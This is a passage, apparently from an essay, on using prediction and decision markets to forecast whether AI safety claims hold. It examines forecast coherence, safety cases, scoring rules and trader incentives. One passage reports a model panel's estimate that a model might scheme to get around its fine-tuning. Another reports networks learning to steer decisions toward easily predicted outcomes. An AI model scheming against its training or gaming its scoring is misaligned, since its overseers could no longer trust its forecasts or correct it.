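*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) finds that Kalshi's parlays across different games, where correlation hardly matters, cost more than the product of their separate prices, and that the excess grows with the number of games. A markup of a tenth would turn a probability of 5% into 5.5%, which a sponsor could tolerate. But for now parlays are not a practical source of forecasts about safety claims, because an exchange would have to approve both outcomes and a professional trader would have to work out how they are related.

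It would be simpler to list the three outcomes in a single market. Polymarket did something similar with *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, which had seven ranges for the company's value and an eighth outcome, "No IPO by December 31, 2027". In early November 2026, buying one contract on each outcome cost 114 cents in total, although together they were certain to pay one dollar. A trader could buy the leading range, 1.5 to 1.75 trillion dollars, at 68.3 cents or sell it at 62.7. Dividing by the chance of an IPO gives a conditional probability between 63% and 70%, which is precise enough for many purposes. A value below 1.25 trillion could be bought at 2.4 cents or sold at 0.6, so its conditional probability was between 0.6% and 2.5%. The failure of an accepted claim is closer to this second case, because it is also unlikely and the gap between prices would be large relative to its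 probability.

### When the answers clash

A forecaster's probabilities may contradict one another. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a model that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% at 40%, and by at least 5% at 50%. At least one of these must be wrong, since anyone who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%. The paper says that such a contradiction is easy to notice but much harder to resolve. A forecaster makes the same mistake about a safety claim by giving "accepted and fails" a higher probability than "fails".

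Suppose the forecasts for the four cells are 4%, 62%, 13% and 31%, which add up to 110%. Dividing each by 1.1 brings the total to 100% and leaves the conditional at 4/66, or 6.1%. Subtracting 2.5 points from each also brings the total to 100%, but it lowers the conditional to 1.5/61, or 2.5%, which is less than half the original. Both corrections produce coherent forecasts, but proportional scaling is safer here because it preserves the ratio the sponsor wants.

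Clashes like this are especially likely when the sponsor splits the cells among forecasters. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) lists cases in which a different language model forecast each outcome of one question. Three models' forecasts for the party of New York's next governor added up to 134%, while the same models' forecasts for the number of international health emergencies in 2026 added up to 71%.

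A different clash arises when the sponsor asks for the conditional directly as a check. Suppose a forecaster gives acceptance 60% and "accepted and fails" 3%, which imply 5%, but says 10% when asked about failure given acceptance. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, derive a repair for exactly this set of three numbers. They imagine an opponent who trades against her at her stated probabilities under the logarithmic rule, and who moves the prices to whatever coherent values guarantee him the largest profit. Those values are the repaired forecast. Writing a for acceptance, q for the direct conditional and j for the joint forecast, the calculation is:

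K = 1 + (1 − a) / (a(1 − q)) = 1.741

B = (1 − q)(1 − j) / (qj) = 291

repaired conditional = 1 / (1 + √(B/K)) = 7.2%

repaired joint = 1 / (1 + √(BK)) = 4.3%.

Acceptance becomes the ratio of the two, 59.3%. The repaired conditional lies between her two answers, and the opponent's guaranteed profit is 0.0054.

That profit is also the amount by which the repaired set beats the original under the logarithmic score, whatever happens. But this improvement is guaranteed only for the three questions together, so a sponsor who cares only about the conditional could end up with a worse score. If the agency accepts the claim and it fails, the repaired conditional of 7.2% scores 0.33 nats worse than her original 10%, while the repaired joint forecast scores 0.35 nats better.

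The check is also lenient. Paleka and colleagues count forecasts as inconsistent when the guaranteed profit from betting against them reaches 0.01, which is about what an opponent could earn from someone who gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The forecaster in the example would pass, although her two answers differ by a factor of two. An insurer would want a stricter test, such as flagging any two answers that differ by more than a quarter. The insurer should then show the forecaster both numbers, ask which she meant, and use the formula only if she can't say.

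### How coherent language models are

AI forecasters can answer all of these questions cheaply, so a sponsor can check their coherence on every claim. Paleka and colleagues tested the coherence of eight language models from 2024, using 500 sets of related questions for each of ten checks (50 for the most expensive model). One check was the rule used here, that the acceptance forecast times the conditional forecast must equal the joint forecast. OpenAI's o1-mini, then a leading reasoning model, broke this rule in 41% of the question sets built from forecasting sites and 66% of those built from news articles.

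Models that broke this rule more badly also forecast worse. The correlation between the size of the violations and the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from the news. The check therefore seems useful for judging forecasts about safety claims, whose outcomes may take years to arrive. The team concedes that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. When the team repaired one small model's answers to make them more consistent, accuracy did not reliably improve, so enforcing consistency seems to be a poor way to improve forecasts.

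Newer models are still incoherent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in various ranges. They collected 365,100 answers across 100 combinations of stock and date. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, like the bets against the forecaster who mispriced her called-off bet. Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest profit that such bets could guarantee per dollar staked. One model gave two neighboring ranges probabilities of 40% and 38.3%, but gave the combined range 81.7%. Buying bets on the two ranges and selling a bet on the combined range guarantees a profit of 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

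The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores varied only between 0.197 and 0.216. A guaranteed profit of 0.2 cents per dollar means that at least one of the model's answers is off by at least 0.2 percentage points. An error of that size hardly changes a conditional calculated as 3% / 60%. But if the joint forecast in 0.3% / 6% is off by 0.2 points, the conditional can be anywhere from 1.7% to 8.3%.

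Joint questions made the forecasts less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks together as well as separately, the guaranteed profit rose by another 0.24 cents. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, also increased incoherence. Averaging five answers to the same question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times. Asking about all 14 events in one query removed nearly all of the incoherence. A sponsor should therefore ask an AI forecaster for all the cells at once. But the sponsor can then no longer use coherence to check the forecasts, since a model that sees the whole list can make its numbers add up without estimating any of them more carefully. The experiments on prompts used one model and one subject, so these effects may differ in size for safety claims.

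Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether models' answers agree when the condition is something they have to work out from evidence. In the invented example, the rule is

P(failure) = 60% × 5% + 40% × 30% = 15%.

Potash gave seven models the same 1,590 prompts, based on short records such as the inspection log of a pump. The models estimated the probability of an outcome (for the pump, a breakdown within 30 days), the probability of each possible cause, and the probability of the outcome given each cause. He asked each question in a separate conversation, then measured the gap between the model's direct estimate for the outcome and the estimate calculated from the other probabilities.

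Potash measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The average gap ranged from 0.08 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. If one route gave a forecast of 5%, a gap of 0.08 would put the other at 5.4%, and a gap of 0.37 would put it at 7.1%. The small gap is encouraging for users of the best models, but Potash left out questions with probabilities below 10% or above 90%, so he did not test the models on rare failures.

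He asked some questions in three wordings, which let him separate random variation from stable contradictions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 both had an average gap of 0.26. GLM's gap mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers should reduce it, but Gemini's contradictions persisted. Longer reasoning did not help, since the two most coherent models reasoned the least.

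Within each model, direct answers that differed from the rebuilt answer by more than 0.5 were two to five times as far from the truth as those that differed by less than 0.1. But the rebuilt answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. A sponsor should therefore investigate when the gap is large, but should not automatically replace the direct answer with the rebuilt one.

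Two models also confused a conditional probability with a causal one. Potash described 300 batteries, some of which technicians had chosen to charge slowly, and asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly regardless of its production line. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67%, the rate among batteries the technicians had charged slowly, but the correct answer was 60.5%. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. Both models had every component right, so applying the back-door formula to their own numbers would have given the correct answer. Each model made only this one error in the test, but a sponsor with a causal question can guard against such errors by asking for the components and calculating the answer itself.

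### Safety cases in parts

A safety case already divides its claim into parts, and a sponsor can ask for a forecast of each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tried this on a small piece of an argument that a model could not help people carry out cyberattacks. Its seven components included the claims that monitoring would detect every new kind of attack within a day and that the developer would take the system offline within a day if the safety claim became false. Reaching 95% confidence in the whole piece required 99.3% confidence in every component.

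They calculated this in two ways. Multiplying the seven probabilities gives 0.993⁷, or 95.2%. Adding up the doubts gives 7 × 0.7%, or 4.9%, which leaves 95.1%. The methods nearly agree when doubts are small, but they rest on different assumptions. Multiplication assumes that the components are independent, so that learning that one is false says nothing about the others. Adding the doubts gives the worst case, which is valid however the components are related. With 95% confidence in each component, the difference is large:

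| How the seven components fail | Chance that all seven hold |
|---|---|
| Never two at once | 65% |
| Independently | 70% |
| Always together | 95% |

Components of a real safety case probably tend to fail together, because a developer that overlooks new attacks may also be slow to shut a system down. This makes the calculated 70% too pessimistic for a chain where every part must hold, but it would make the calculation too optimistic for an argument with backups. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, both fail only 1% of the time when they are independent, but they may both fail as much as 10% of the time when they share a flaw. Barrett and colleagues warn that their 99.3% applies only to independent claims that must all be true, and suggest that several diverse arguments for the same claim might do better.

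A forecaster can avoid assuming that the components are independent by estimating the probability that the first holds, then the probability that the second holds given that the first does, and so on, and multiplying the results. For a conditional forecast, each probability must also assume that the claim was accepted. If the components are independent, a 2.3% chance of failure for each gives the 15% failure rate for all claims, while the 5% rate among accepted claims requires a chance of only 0.7% for each. A forecaster who judges the components without considering what the reviewers would have caught is estimating the 15% rate for all claims.

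The product also measures confidence in the argument, and a claim can be true even if the argument for it is wrong. METR took roughly this view of Anthropic's August report. It agreed that the risk was low, but not mainly because of the safeguards. If the argument is logically valid, the chance that the claim is false is therefore at most the chance that at least one component is false.

Barrett and colleagues built a panel of language models to get probabilities for individual doubts. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise. All 50 experts were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, playing roles such as economist or technology futurist. The panel ran for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten points. The final answer gave more weight to experts whose estimates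 changed little between rounds.

The team found that the panel was better calibrated than Metaculus's human forecasters on 100 settled questions from the site, meaning its probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely. The panel also tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed (p = 0.053). The team then asked it about eight possible flaws in the cyberattack argument. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that a model would scheme to get around its fine-tuning. Ten repeat runs produced similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points.

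Barrett and colleagues value this reproducibility, but 50 copies of one model share the same training and probably the same blind spots. Repeating the exercise shows what GPT-4o-mini tends to answer, not how likely the flaw is. The weighting also penalizes an expert who changes her estimate for a good reason. The panel's answers to seven quite different questions fall within eleven points of each other, which suggests that it may not distinguish much between one doubt and another.

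The figures are far below the 99.3% the argument needs. The panel put a 67% chance on the worry that developers have too little incentive to shut a system down. If that worry is enough to defeat the claim about taking the system offline within a day, confidence in the whole argument can't exceed 33%, however strong the other six components are. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the system or the safety case to remove or reduce most of these doubts, so the sponsor would have to repeat the questions for the version the developer submits.

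## Paying for forecasts that decide acceptance

Suppose the agency will accept a claim if a market's forecast chance of failure is below 10% when trading closes, and reject it otherwise. Trades are conditional on acceptance, so everyone gets a refund if the agency rejects the claim. The price is at 5%, but the last trader has found a weakness in the safeguards and believes the chance of failure is 20%.

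If she reports 20%, the agency rejects the claim and refunds her money, so she earns nothing for preventing a bad decision. If she reports 9.9%, the agency accepts the claim and pays her for improving the forecast. Under the Brier score, she can expect an improvement of

(0.05 − 0.20)² − (0.099 − 0.20)² = 0.0123.

At $1,000 per unit of score, the lie earns her $12.30. The logarithmic score doesn't help, because reporting 9.9% would also raise her expected score by 0.094 nats.

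Another trader who knows about the weakness can't profit by raising the forecast any further, since the agency would then reject the claim. The agency therefore sees 9.9% and accepts a claim that the best-informed traders think has a 20% chance of failing. Lowering the threshold to 8% doesn't fix this, because the same trader would then report 7.9% and expect to earn $7.86.

Traders can also profit by misreporting their forecasts to get a claim accepted. Suppose the price is 15% and a trader thinks the probability is 12%. If she reports 12%, the agency still rejects the claim and she earns nothing. If she reports 9.9%, the agency accepts it and she expects to earn 46 cents, even though she thinks the agency should have rejected it by its own standard.

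Neither trader cares whether the model is released. A trader who gains from the release itself, such as an employee of the developer, has another reason to lie.

### Why ordinary scores fail

A decision rule turns forecasts into an action, and a deterministic one always picks the same action for the same forecasts. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule is strictly proper under a deterministic decision rule. The forecaster receives no score for options the decision maker rejects, so she can misreport those without lowering her score.

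A decision maker might not mind that, as long as the forecasts for the chosen option are honest. Chen and Kash define a weaker standard, quasi-strict properness. The rule must be proper, and a forecaster must lose money if she misreports her forecast for an option that her report gives some chance of being chosen.

The familiar scores fail even this test. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, recounts Othman and Sandholm's example of a choice between two options, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with 25%. The decision maker takes whichever has the higher forecast and pays the expert by the logarithmic score. With base-10 logarithms, an honest expert expects log 0.5, or −0.301. If she says that the first option has only a 20% chance, the decision maker takes the second, and she expects

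0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75 = −0.244.

Her lie halves the chance of success but improves her score, because a 25% event is easier to predict than a 50% one. Oesterheld and Conitzer give a more extreme case in *Decision Scoring Rules*, in which the best option could lead to any of several equally likely outcomes and another option is certain to end badly. An expert paid by the Brier score will recommend the option that is certain to end badly. A safety reviewer choosing between two sets of safeguards would have the same problem with a forecaster who is sure that one set will fail.

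#### A rule for one expert

Othman and Sandholm found a payment rule that works when one expert advises a decision maker who always takes the option most likely to succeed. If p is her forecast for the chosen option, she receives 2p − p² if it succeeds and −p² if it fails. An honest expert expects to earn p². For example, if the better option has a 0.5 chance of success and the worse one 0.25, she expects 0.25 if the decision maker takes the better option and 0.0625 if she steers him to the worse one, so she no longer gains by lying.

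The agency could adapt this rule to its threshold. Let h be the expert's forecast that the claim will hold. If the agency accepts the claim, it pays her 1,000 × (2h − h²) dollars if the claim holds and charges her 1,000 × h² dollars if it fails. If the agency rejects the claim, it pays her a fixed 810 dollars, the same amount an honest expert would expect from an accepted claim with exactly a 10% chance of failing. An expert who believes the chance of failure is 20% gets 810 dollars for saying so, but expects only 630 dollars if she says 9.9% and the agency accepts. An expert who believes the chance is 5% expects 902.50 dollars if she reports it honestly, which is more than she would get from a rejection, so she has no reason to get a good claim rejected. The agency can add the same fee to every payment if it doesn't want her to owe money after a failure.

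The rule fails in a market, where a trader is paid only for how much her score improves on the previous forecast's. If the agency rejects, the previous forecast would also have earned $810, so she earns nothing. If she reports 9.9% and the agency accepts, the difference is still $12.30. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can fix this when traders predict for a decision maker who always picks the best option.

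Chen and colleagues illustrate the failure with a project manager choosing between two developers. The market puts the chance of finishing on time at 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because she has not improved the forecast for B. If she raises A's forecast to 70% and also pushes B's below that, the manager hires A, and the expert profits from having been right about A.

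The problem also arises when the expert has bad news. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company whose market gives a solar project a two-thirds chance of making a profit and a wind project a 40% chance. An expert knows that the solar project's chance is only one third. If she reports honestly, the company chooses wind and she scores zero. If she also claims that the wind project has no chance, the company invests in solar and she expects a score of 2/9. The company then pays her for her accurate solar forecast, even though her false wind forecast led it to choose the worse project.

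#### Joint outcomes

A market on the three joint outcomes ("accepted and fails", "accepted and holds" and "rejected") avoids refunds, but it lets a trader profit from a rejection that her own forecast causes. Suppose this market gives acceptance a 95% chance, and an accepted claim a 5% chance of failing. The trader who believes the chance of failure is 20% can report that and bet on the rejection that will follow. Under the logarithmic score, she earns ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, whereas she would expect only 0.15 nats from reporting 9.9% and getting the claim accepted.

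Unfortunately, a trader with no information can do the same. Even if she agrees with the 5% forecast, she can raise it to 10.1%, make the agency reject a sound claim, and collect the same 3.0 nats. This market rewards whoever makes the last surprising change to the decision. Joint forecasts are therefore safe to use only when somebody else makes the decision.

### Dividing by the chance of acceptance

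Chen and colleagues found a payment rule that gives traders an incentive to forecast honestly. The decision maker must give every option some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are. This property is called full support. After she acts, she pays each trader the usual score divided by the probability she had given to the action she took.

The proof takes one line. If d is the probability of an action, a trader expects to receive, for that action,

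d × (1/d) × expected score = expected score.

The probability of each action cancels, so she can't raise her expected payment by making an action more or less likely. Her total expected payment is the same as it would be from separate prediction markets, one for each action, that were all certain to pay. Honesty is best in each of those markets, so it is best in the decision market too. As in an ordinary market, this holds only for a trader who considers one trade at a time.

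Suppose the agency accepts every claim with a forecast below 10%, and picks 2% of the others at random and accepts those too. It multiplies the payments on the randomly accepted claims by 50. The trader who believes 20% then faces these expected earnings, at 1,000 dollars per unit of Brier score:

| Payment scheme | She reports 20% | She reports 9.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim above the threshold rejected, with refunds | $0 | $12.30 |
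| 2% of those claims accepted, ordinary payments | $0.45 | $12.30 |
| 2% of those claims accepted, payments multiplied by 50 | $22.50 | $12.30 |

As the second row shows, random acceptance isn't enough to make her honest without the multiplier. The agency never has to reject a good claim at random, because this market covers only acceptance. It would have to if it also ran a market conditional on rejection.

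Chen and colleagues also prove that a strictly proper decision market requires full support. If two traders disagree only about an option that the decision maker will certainly not take, neither can earn anything from her opinion about it. The trader whose honest report has the lower expected payment could then lie by copying the other's report and expect to earn more. If the expected payments are equal, either trader could copy the other and expect to earn the same. So if the agency never accepts a claim with a high forecast, it can't use payments on accepted claims to get honest forecasts about such claims.

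#### What the multiplier costs

The payments grow without limit as the chance of acceptance approaches zero. In the earlier market with Ana and Ben, the sponsor could lose at most 230 dollars. That maximum rises to about 11,500 dollars with a 2% chance of acceptance and to 230,000 dollars with a 0.1% chance. The sponsor's expected loss doesn't rise, because it makes these payments so rarely, but it must still be able to cover them.

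The trader also faces a much bigger gamble. In the third row of the table, an honest report has a 98% chance of earning nothing, a 1.6% chance of losing $1,875 and a 0.4% chance of winning $13,125. The lie has an 80% chance of losing about $7 and a 20% chance of winning about $91. The honest report has the higher expected value, but a trader who dislikes risk, or who can't put down a $1,875 deposit, may well prefer the lie.

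A sponsor with a fixed budget can work out the smallest chance of accepting a claim that it can afford. In the rule that Chen and colleagues call approx-max, this chance is the largest possible payment at ordinary stakes divided by the budget, and the remaining probability goes to the preferred action. The drawback for safety is that the sponsor must accept claims that traders are sure will fail more often than claims they only doubt. Suppose the budget is 5,000 dollars. If traders have raised the forecast of failure from 10% to 20%, the sponsor owes at most 69 dollars at ordinary stakes, so it must accept the claim 1.4% of the time. If they have become certain that the claim will fail, it owes up to 230 dollars and must accept the claim 4.6% of the time. Using the same chance for every claim above the threshold avoids this, but the sponsor then has to set aside enough money for the worst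 case.

Traders may find it easier to buy shares than to report probabilities. *Securities Based Decision Markets* proposes a version in which a winning share pays one dollar divided by the probability of the action the agency took. If the chance of acceptance is 2%, a share in failure pays 50 dollars when the agency accepts the claim and the claim fails. A trader who thinks an accepted claim has a 20% chance of failing values the share at 0.02 × 0.20 × 50 dollars, or 20 cents. She gets no refund if the agency rejects the claim, whereas a conditional market would refund her.

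This limits a trader's loss to what she paid for her shares, but it makes the sponsor's potential loss unlimited. A trader can buy one share in "fails" and one in "holds" for a dollar in total, without changing the forecast, and receive 50 dollars if the agency accepts. The pair is a bet only on whether the agency accepts, and she can buy as many pairs as she likes. The paper suggests that outside insurers could take the other side of such bets, which would make the sponsor's maximum loss predictable. It also shows that traders don't need to know the chance of acceptance when they trade, as long as they trust that it will not be zero.

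Few studies have tested these payments. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated agents that each held part of the information needed for a repeated choice. They report that agents scored in this way could learn to solve the problem. This is some evidence that the incentives work on software that learns from its payments, but it doesn't show how people would react to a 98% chance of earning nothing.

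### Accepting doubtful claims at random

There is a case for the lottery. If a failure does 20 million dollars of damage, accepting a claim with a 20% chance of failing has an expected cost of 4 million dollars. When the forecast stays at 9.9%, the agency always accepts that claim. With honest forecasts, it would accept the claim 2% of the time, at an expected cost of 80,000 dollars.

But the agency also has to run the lottery on claims it would have rejected. In the original example it rejects 40 claims out of 100, and 30% of those would fail. Accepting 2% of those 40 adds an expected 0.24 failures, or 4.8 million dollars of damage. The lottery pays for itself only if it uncovers at least two hidden 20% risks among every 100 claims. If release itself makes failure more likely, the expected damage is higher.

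Nobody could make that calculation for a model that might help someone kill a million people. Patients in randomized medical trials consent, and their doctors don't know beforehand which treatment is better. The agency would be releasing a model that traders in its own market had just judged dangerous, to people who never agreed to take part, and no agency should do this when the risk is catastrophic.

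The agency probably wouldn't follow through either. Chen and colleagues concede that hiring a slower developer for the sake of honest forecasts is "simply not credible behavior", and say that decision markets probably need a more credible mechanism before they can be used in practice. Traders who doubt that the agency will follow through can again gain by lying. In the example, honesty pays only if the trader thinks there is at least a 55% chance that the agency will honor a draw that tells it to accept. Traders whose beliefs are closer to the threshold have less to gain from honesty, so they need to be more confident that the agency will honor the draw, and a trader who believes 10.1% would have to be almost certain.

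A limited lottery is easier to defend. Suppose the agency accepts 10% of claims with forecasts between 10% and 15%, multiplies those payments by ten, and rejects everything above 15%. The trader who believes 20% still won't report that, because she would earn nothing. Her best report is now 14.9%, which has an expected reward of $19.90. She still understates the risk, but this does much less harm because the agency will reject the claim nine times out of ten. An agency could reasonably do this for modest, reversible risks, such as a model that sometimes leaks customer data.

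### Advice without a lottery

The agency can avoid randomizing if it asks one expert for a recommendation instead of running a market, as in the 810-dollar rule. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe all such rules and show that they amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's results. An expert who owns a share of the results wants the best action. If she can buy shares at a range of prices, the number she buys also reveals how good she expects the results to be.

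To use this, the agency has to put a value on every outcome. If an accepted claim is worth 1 when it holds and 0 when it fails, a threshold of 10% means a rejection is worth 0.9. Assigning such values may be acceptable for data leaks, but any number is contentious for a catastrophe. Hudson considers the difficulty of specifying these values a serious drawback.

The payments can reward the expert for a good recommendation and for an accurate estimate of its expected value, but Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that these payments can't strictly reward any further detail about what might happen. Suppose success is worth 1, a minor failure 0.5 and a complete failure 0. A 10% chance of a minor failure and a 5% chance of a complete one both give an expected value of 0.95, so the expert has no financial reason to say which she expects. If she recommends rejection, the agency learns only that she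 puts the risk above its threshold, so an insurer or regulator who wants to know whether the risk is 12% or 60% has to get that estimate from someone else.

When several experts advise, they also must not sell shares short, because anyone who did would profit if the project went badly. An ordinary conditional market breaks this rule whenever a trader bets on failure. The trader in the example at the start of this section makes money when the agency accepts a bad claim and the claim fails.

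The agency can also split the work. One expert recommends acceptance or rejection, and her payment depends on the result. Once the decision is final, other forecasters estimate the chance that an accepted claim will fail. A proper score is safe for them because they can no longer influence the decision. The insurer gets its 5%, but the forecasts come too late to help the agency decide on that claim.

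#### Making forecasters compete

Hudson still uses the forecasts to make the decision but changes how they are scored. Each of two or more forecasters receives her own score minus the average score of the others. If one of them steers the decision maker towards a predictable option, everyone's score improves equally, so she gains nothing. Hudson proves that the decision maker can then always take the best option without a lottery, and that among symmetric scoring rules, only those that are zero-sum in this way make this possible.

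The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the same things. Suppose two of them both put the probability at 20%, and the agency goes by whichever forecast is more favorable. If one says 9.9% and the other says 20%, the agency accepts, and the liar expects to lose 0.0102 to her honest rival. If both say 9.9%, either could expect to gain the same amount by switching to the truth, since the agency would still accept. So both end up reporting 20%, and the agency rejects.

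Now suppose only one forecaster has found the weakness, and the other honestly says 5%. If the agency goes by the more favorable forecast, it accepts the claim, so it pays the first forecaster for her discovery but ignores it. If the agency averages the two forecasts, her honest 20% brings the average to 12.5%, the agency rejects the claim, and she earns nothing. She would do better to say 14.9%, which keeps the average just below 10% and gives her an expected payment of 0.0199. Averaging therefore again gives her an incentive to hide bad news when only she has found it, which is when the agency most needs to hear it.

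The assumption is more plausible for two copies of an AI model that have read the same documents. Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained without competition learned to steer the decision towards actions that were easy to predict, and their forecasts for the other actions got worse. Networks trained to compete didn't do this, and competition also removed the behaviour from networks that had already learned it. Competition still worked in a version where the two forecasts differed somewhat because they came from random variations of a single network. But that difference is much smaller than the difference between a forecaster that knows about a flaw and one that doesn't.

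### Testing instead of accepting

The agency needs outcomes for some of the claims it rejects, but it can get them without releasing the models. In the invented example, the laboratory runs its trial on every model, accepted or not. If the market pays according to that trial, nobody gets a refund, and the trader who believes the probability is 20% expects to receive $22.50 for saying so. The agency can then reject every claim above the threshold and still get honest forecasts.

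Testing everything is expensive, so the laboratory could test a random fifth of the rejected models, and the market could multiply the payments for forecasts about those models by five. In the example, this means 8 tests for every 100 claims. The mathematics is the same as for random acceptance, but an unlucky draw leads to a laboratory trial rather than the release of a model the agency wanted to reject. The agency could require developers to deposit a copy of each model before it decides, so that they can't withhold the model if it is rejected.

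The same trial has to settle both accepted and rejected claims. Suppose instead that the market settled accepted claims by real-world failures and rejected ones by the trial, and that the trader thinks the claim has a 20% chance of failing in use but only a 12% chance of failing the trial. Reporting 12% would get the claim rejected and earn her an expected $4.90, while reporting 9.9% would get it accepted and earn her an expected $12.30, so she would again understate the risk.

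The trial misses failures that appear only after release. In the earlier table of release effects, 30% of the rejected claims fail when the model stays private, but 45% would fail after release. A market on the trial can miss those 15 points even if every trader reports honestly. The agency could set a stricter threshold to allow for the difference, but it would have to guess how much stricter.

A restricted release gets closer to real use. The agency might let 1,000 vetted customers use a doubtful model for three months under close monitoring. This would test how the safeguards cope with ordinary work but reveal little about rare or determined attackers. If one user in 10,000 would find a weakness, a group of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of finding it, while 100,000 users almost certainly would. Vetting also removes the people most likely to look for weaknesses. The market's forecast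 would apply only to failure among trusted customers, so an insurer covering a full release could not use it directly.

Another option is to pay for evidence. If the trader can demonstrate the weakness, a fixed reward for a working demonstration gives her a reason to come forward whatever happens to the claim. But it gives no incentive to a forecaster who has only a well-founded suspicion.

#### A decision market that ran

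*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) used a decision market to choose which published findings to test again. The candidates were 41 social science experiments published in one leading journal between 2015 and 2018. For two weeks in November 2021, 162 researchers traded on whether each finding would hold up in a new experiment. Each trader had 100 tokens, worth $50, and together they made 4,412 trades.

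The traders knew in advance that the team would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the remaining 17. A correct share in any of the 24 studies at the extremes paid one token. Each of the other 17 had a 2 in 17 chance of being repeated, so a correct share in a randomly drawn study paid 17/2, or 8.5 tokens. Shares in the 15 studies that the team didn't repeat paid nothing.

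| Group | Average forecast of success | Findings that held up |
|---|---|---|
| 12 highest prices | 86.6% | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| 12 lowest prices | 29.6% | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| 2 drawn at random | not reported separately | 0 of 2 |

The new experiments were on average 3.5 times as large as the originals, so chance is less likely to explain the failures. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.505 (p = 0.008). The team calls this result suggestive because it had set a significance threshold of 0.005 beforehand. It had expected a correlation of about 0.67, partly because it chose the studies with the most extreme prices. The market's Brier score was 0.188, better than the 0.249 from forecasting the overall success rate of 54% for every study.

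These results show that a decision market with the right payments can run and produce useful forecasts. But no comparison group traded with ordinary refunds, so the results don't show whether the payments made anyone more honest. The market also didn't test how traders handle rare events, because the lowest price was 20.9%. The multiplier of 8.5 was much smaller than the 50 that a 2% chance of acceptance would require.

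The random draw was easy to accept because it only decided whether to run a test. The team had to run two extra experiments, which put nobody at risk. An agency that tests a random share of rejected models would be in much the same position, so this study is better evidence for random testing than for random acceptance.

Before trading, the same researchers had answered a survey about all 41 studies, with no payment for accuracy. The survey's Brier score was 0.202, not significantly worse than the market's (p = 0.24), and its average forecasts correlated with the market's prices at 0.9. The market's average absolute error was somewhat smaller (0.353 against 0.421, p = 0.03). Holzmeister and colleagues conclude that simple polls may be a practical alternative, since they take fewer resources. A poll also has an advantage for an agency with a threshold, because a forecaster paid a flat fee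 loses nothing by reporting 20%. However, the fee gives her no incentive to look for the weakness.

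## Funding a market with few traders

The replication market had 162 traders, and most social scientists could form a view on its 41 experiments. A market on one model's safeguards would probably get a dozen traders at most, and ordinary betting markets work badly with so few. Fortnow and Sami give an example from the betting site Intrade in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2018). In January 2012, heavy trading put Barack Obama's chance of re-election between 53.3% and 53.9%. But in the market on whether Sarah Palin would endorse Mitt Romney, the best offers to buy and sell were 15.1% and 99.0%, a gap so wide that the prices gave almost no information about the likely outcome.

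### Why the money stays away

People trade either to profit from what they know or to protect themselves against a loss, as Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) note in a proposal for markets on the effects of AI. An insurer that covers accepted models might want protection, but there are few such insurers, and they would all want to buy "fails".

Sports markets attract traders because fans enjoy betting, but few people would bet on a laboratory trial for fun. That leaves people who think they know something. Without a subsidy, one trader's gain is another's loss, so a sensible trader should be wary of anyone keen to bet against her. Hanson takes the extreme case, in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they don't. Nobody will trade with her, so the market price won't reflect what she knows.

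Running a separate market for each claim makes the shortage of traders worse. Anthropic's August risk report rested on eight numbered claims, and a trader would have to study the settlement rules for each one before earning anything.

### How a wrong price survives

Suppose a market conditional on acceptance gives a claim an 8% chance of failing, and a trader believes the chance is 5%. She can buy "holds" at 92 cents. If the agency is certain to accept, her contract is worth 95 cents on average, a gain of 3.3%. If the chance of acceptance is 60%, she has a 40% chance of a refund, and her expected gain falls to 2.0%.

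If the market takes two years to settle and cash earns 4% a year, she could make 8.2% by leaving her money in the bank. A quick refund after a rejection would free her money early, but this would not change the comparison. So she would leave the price at 8%, although she thinks it is too high by more than half.

If acceptance were certain, the price would have to rise above 12% before she could earn more by buying "holds" than by leaving her money in the bank. With a 60% chance of acceptance and all the money tied up for two years, it would have to rise above 16%. A price that is too low is easier to correct. At 4%, "fails" would cost 4 cents and be worth 5, a gain of 25%, or 15% after allowing for refunds. A market on an unlikely failure will therefore tend to overstate the risk. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) cites earlier research that found the same bias in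 betting on events far in the future.

### How much people trade now

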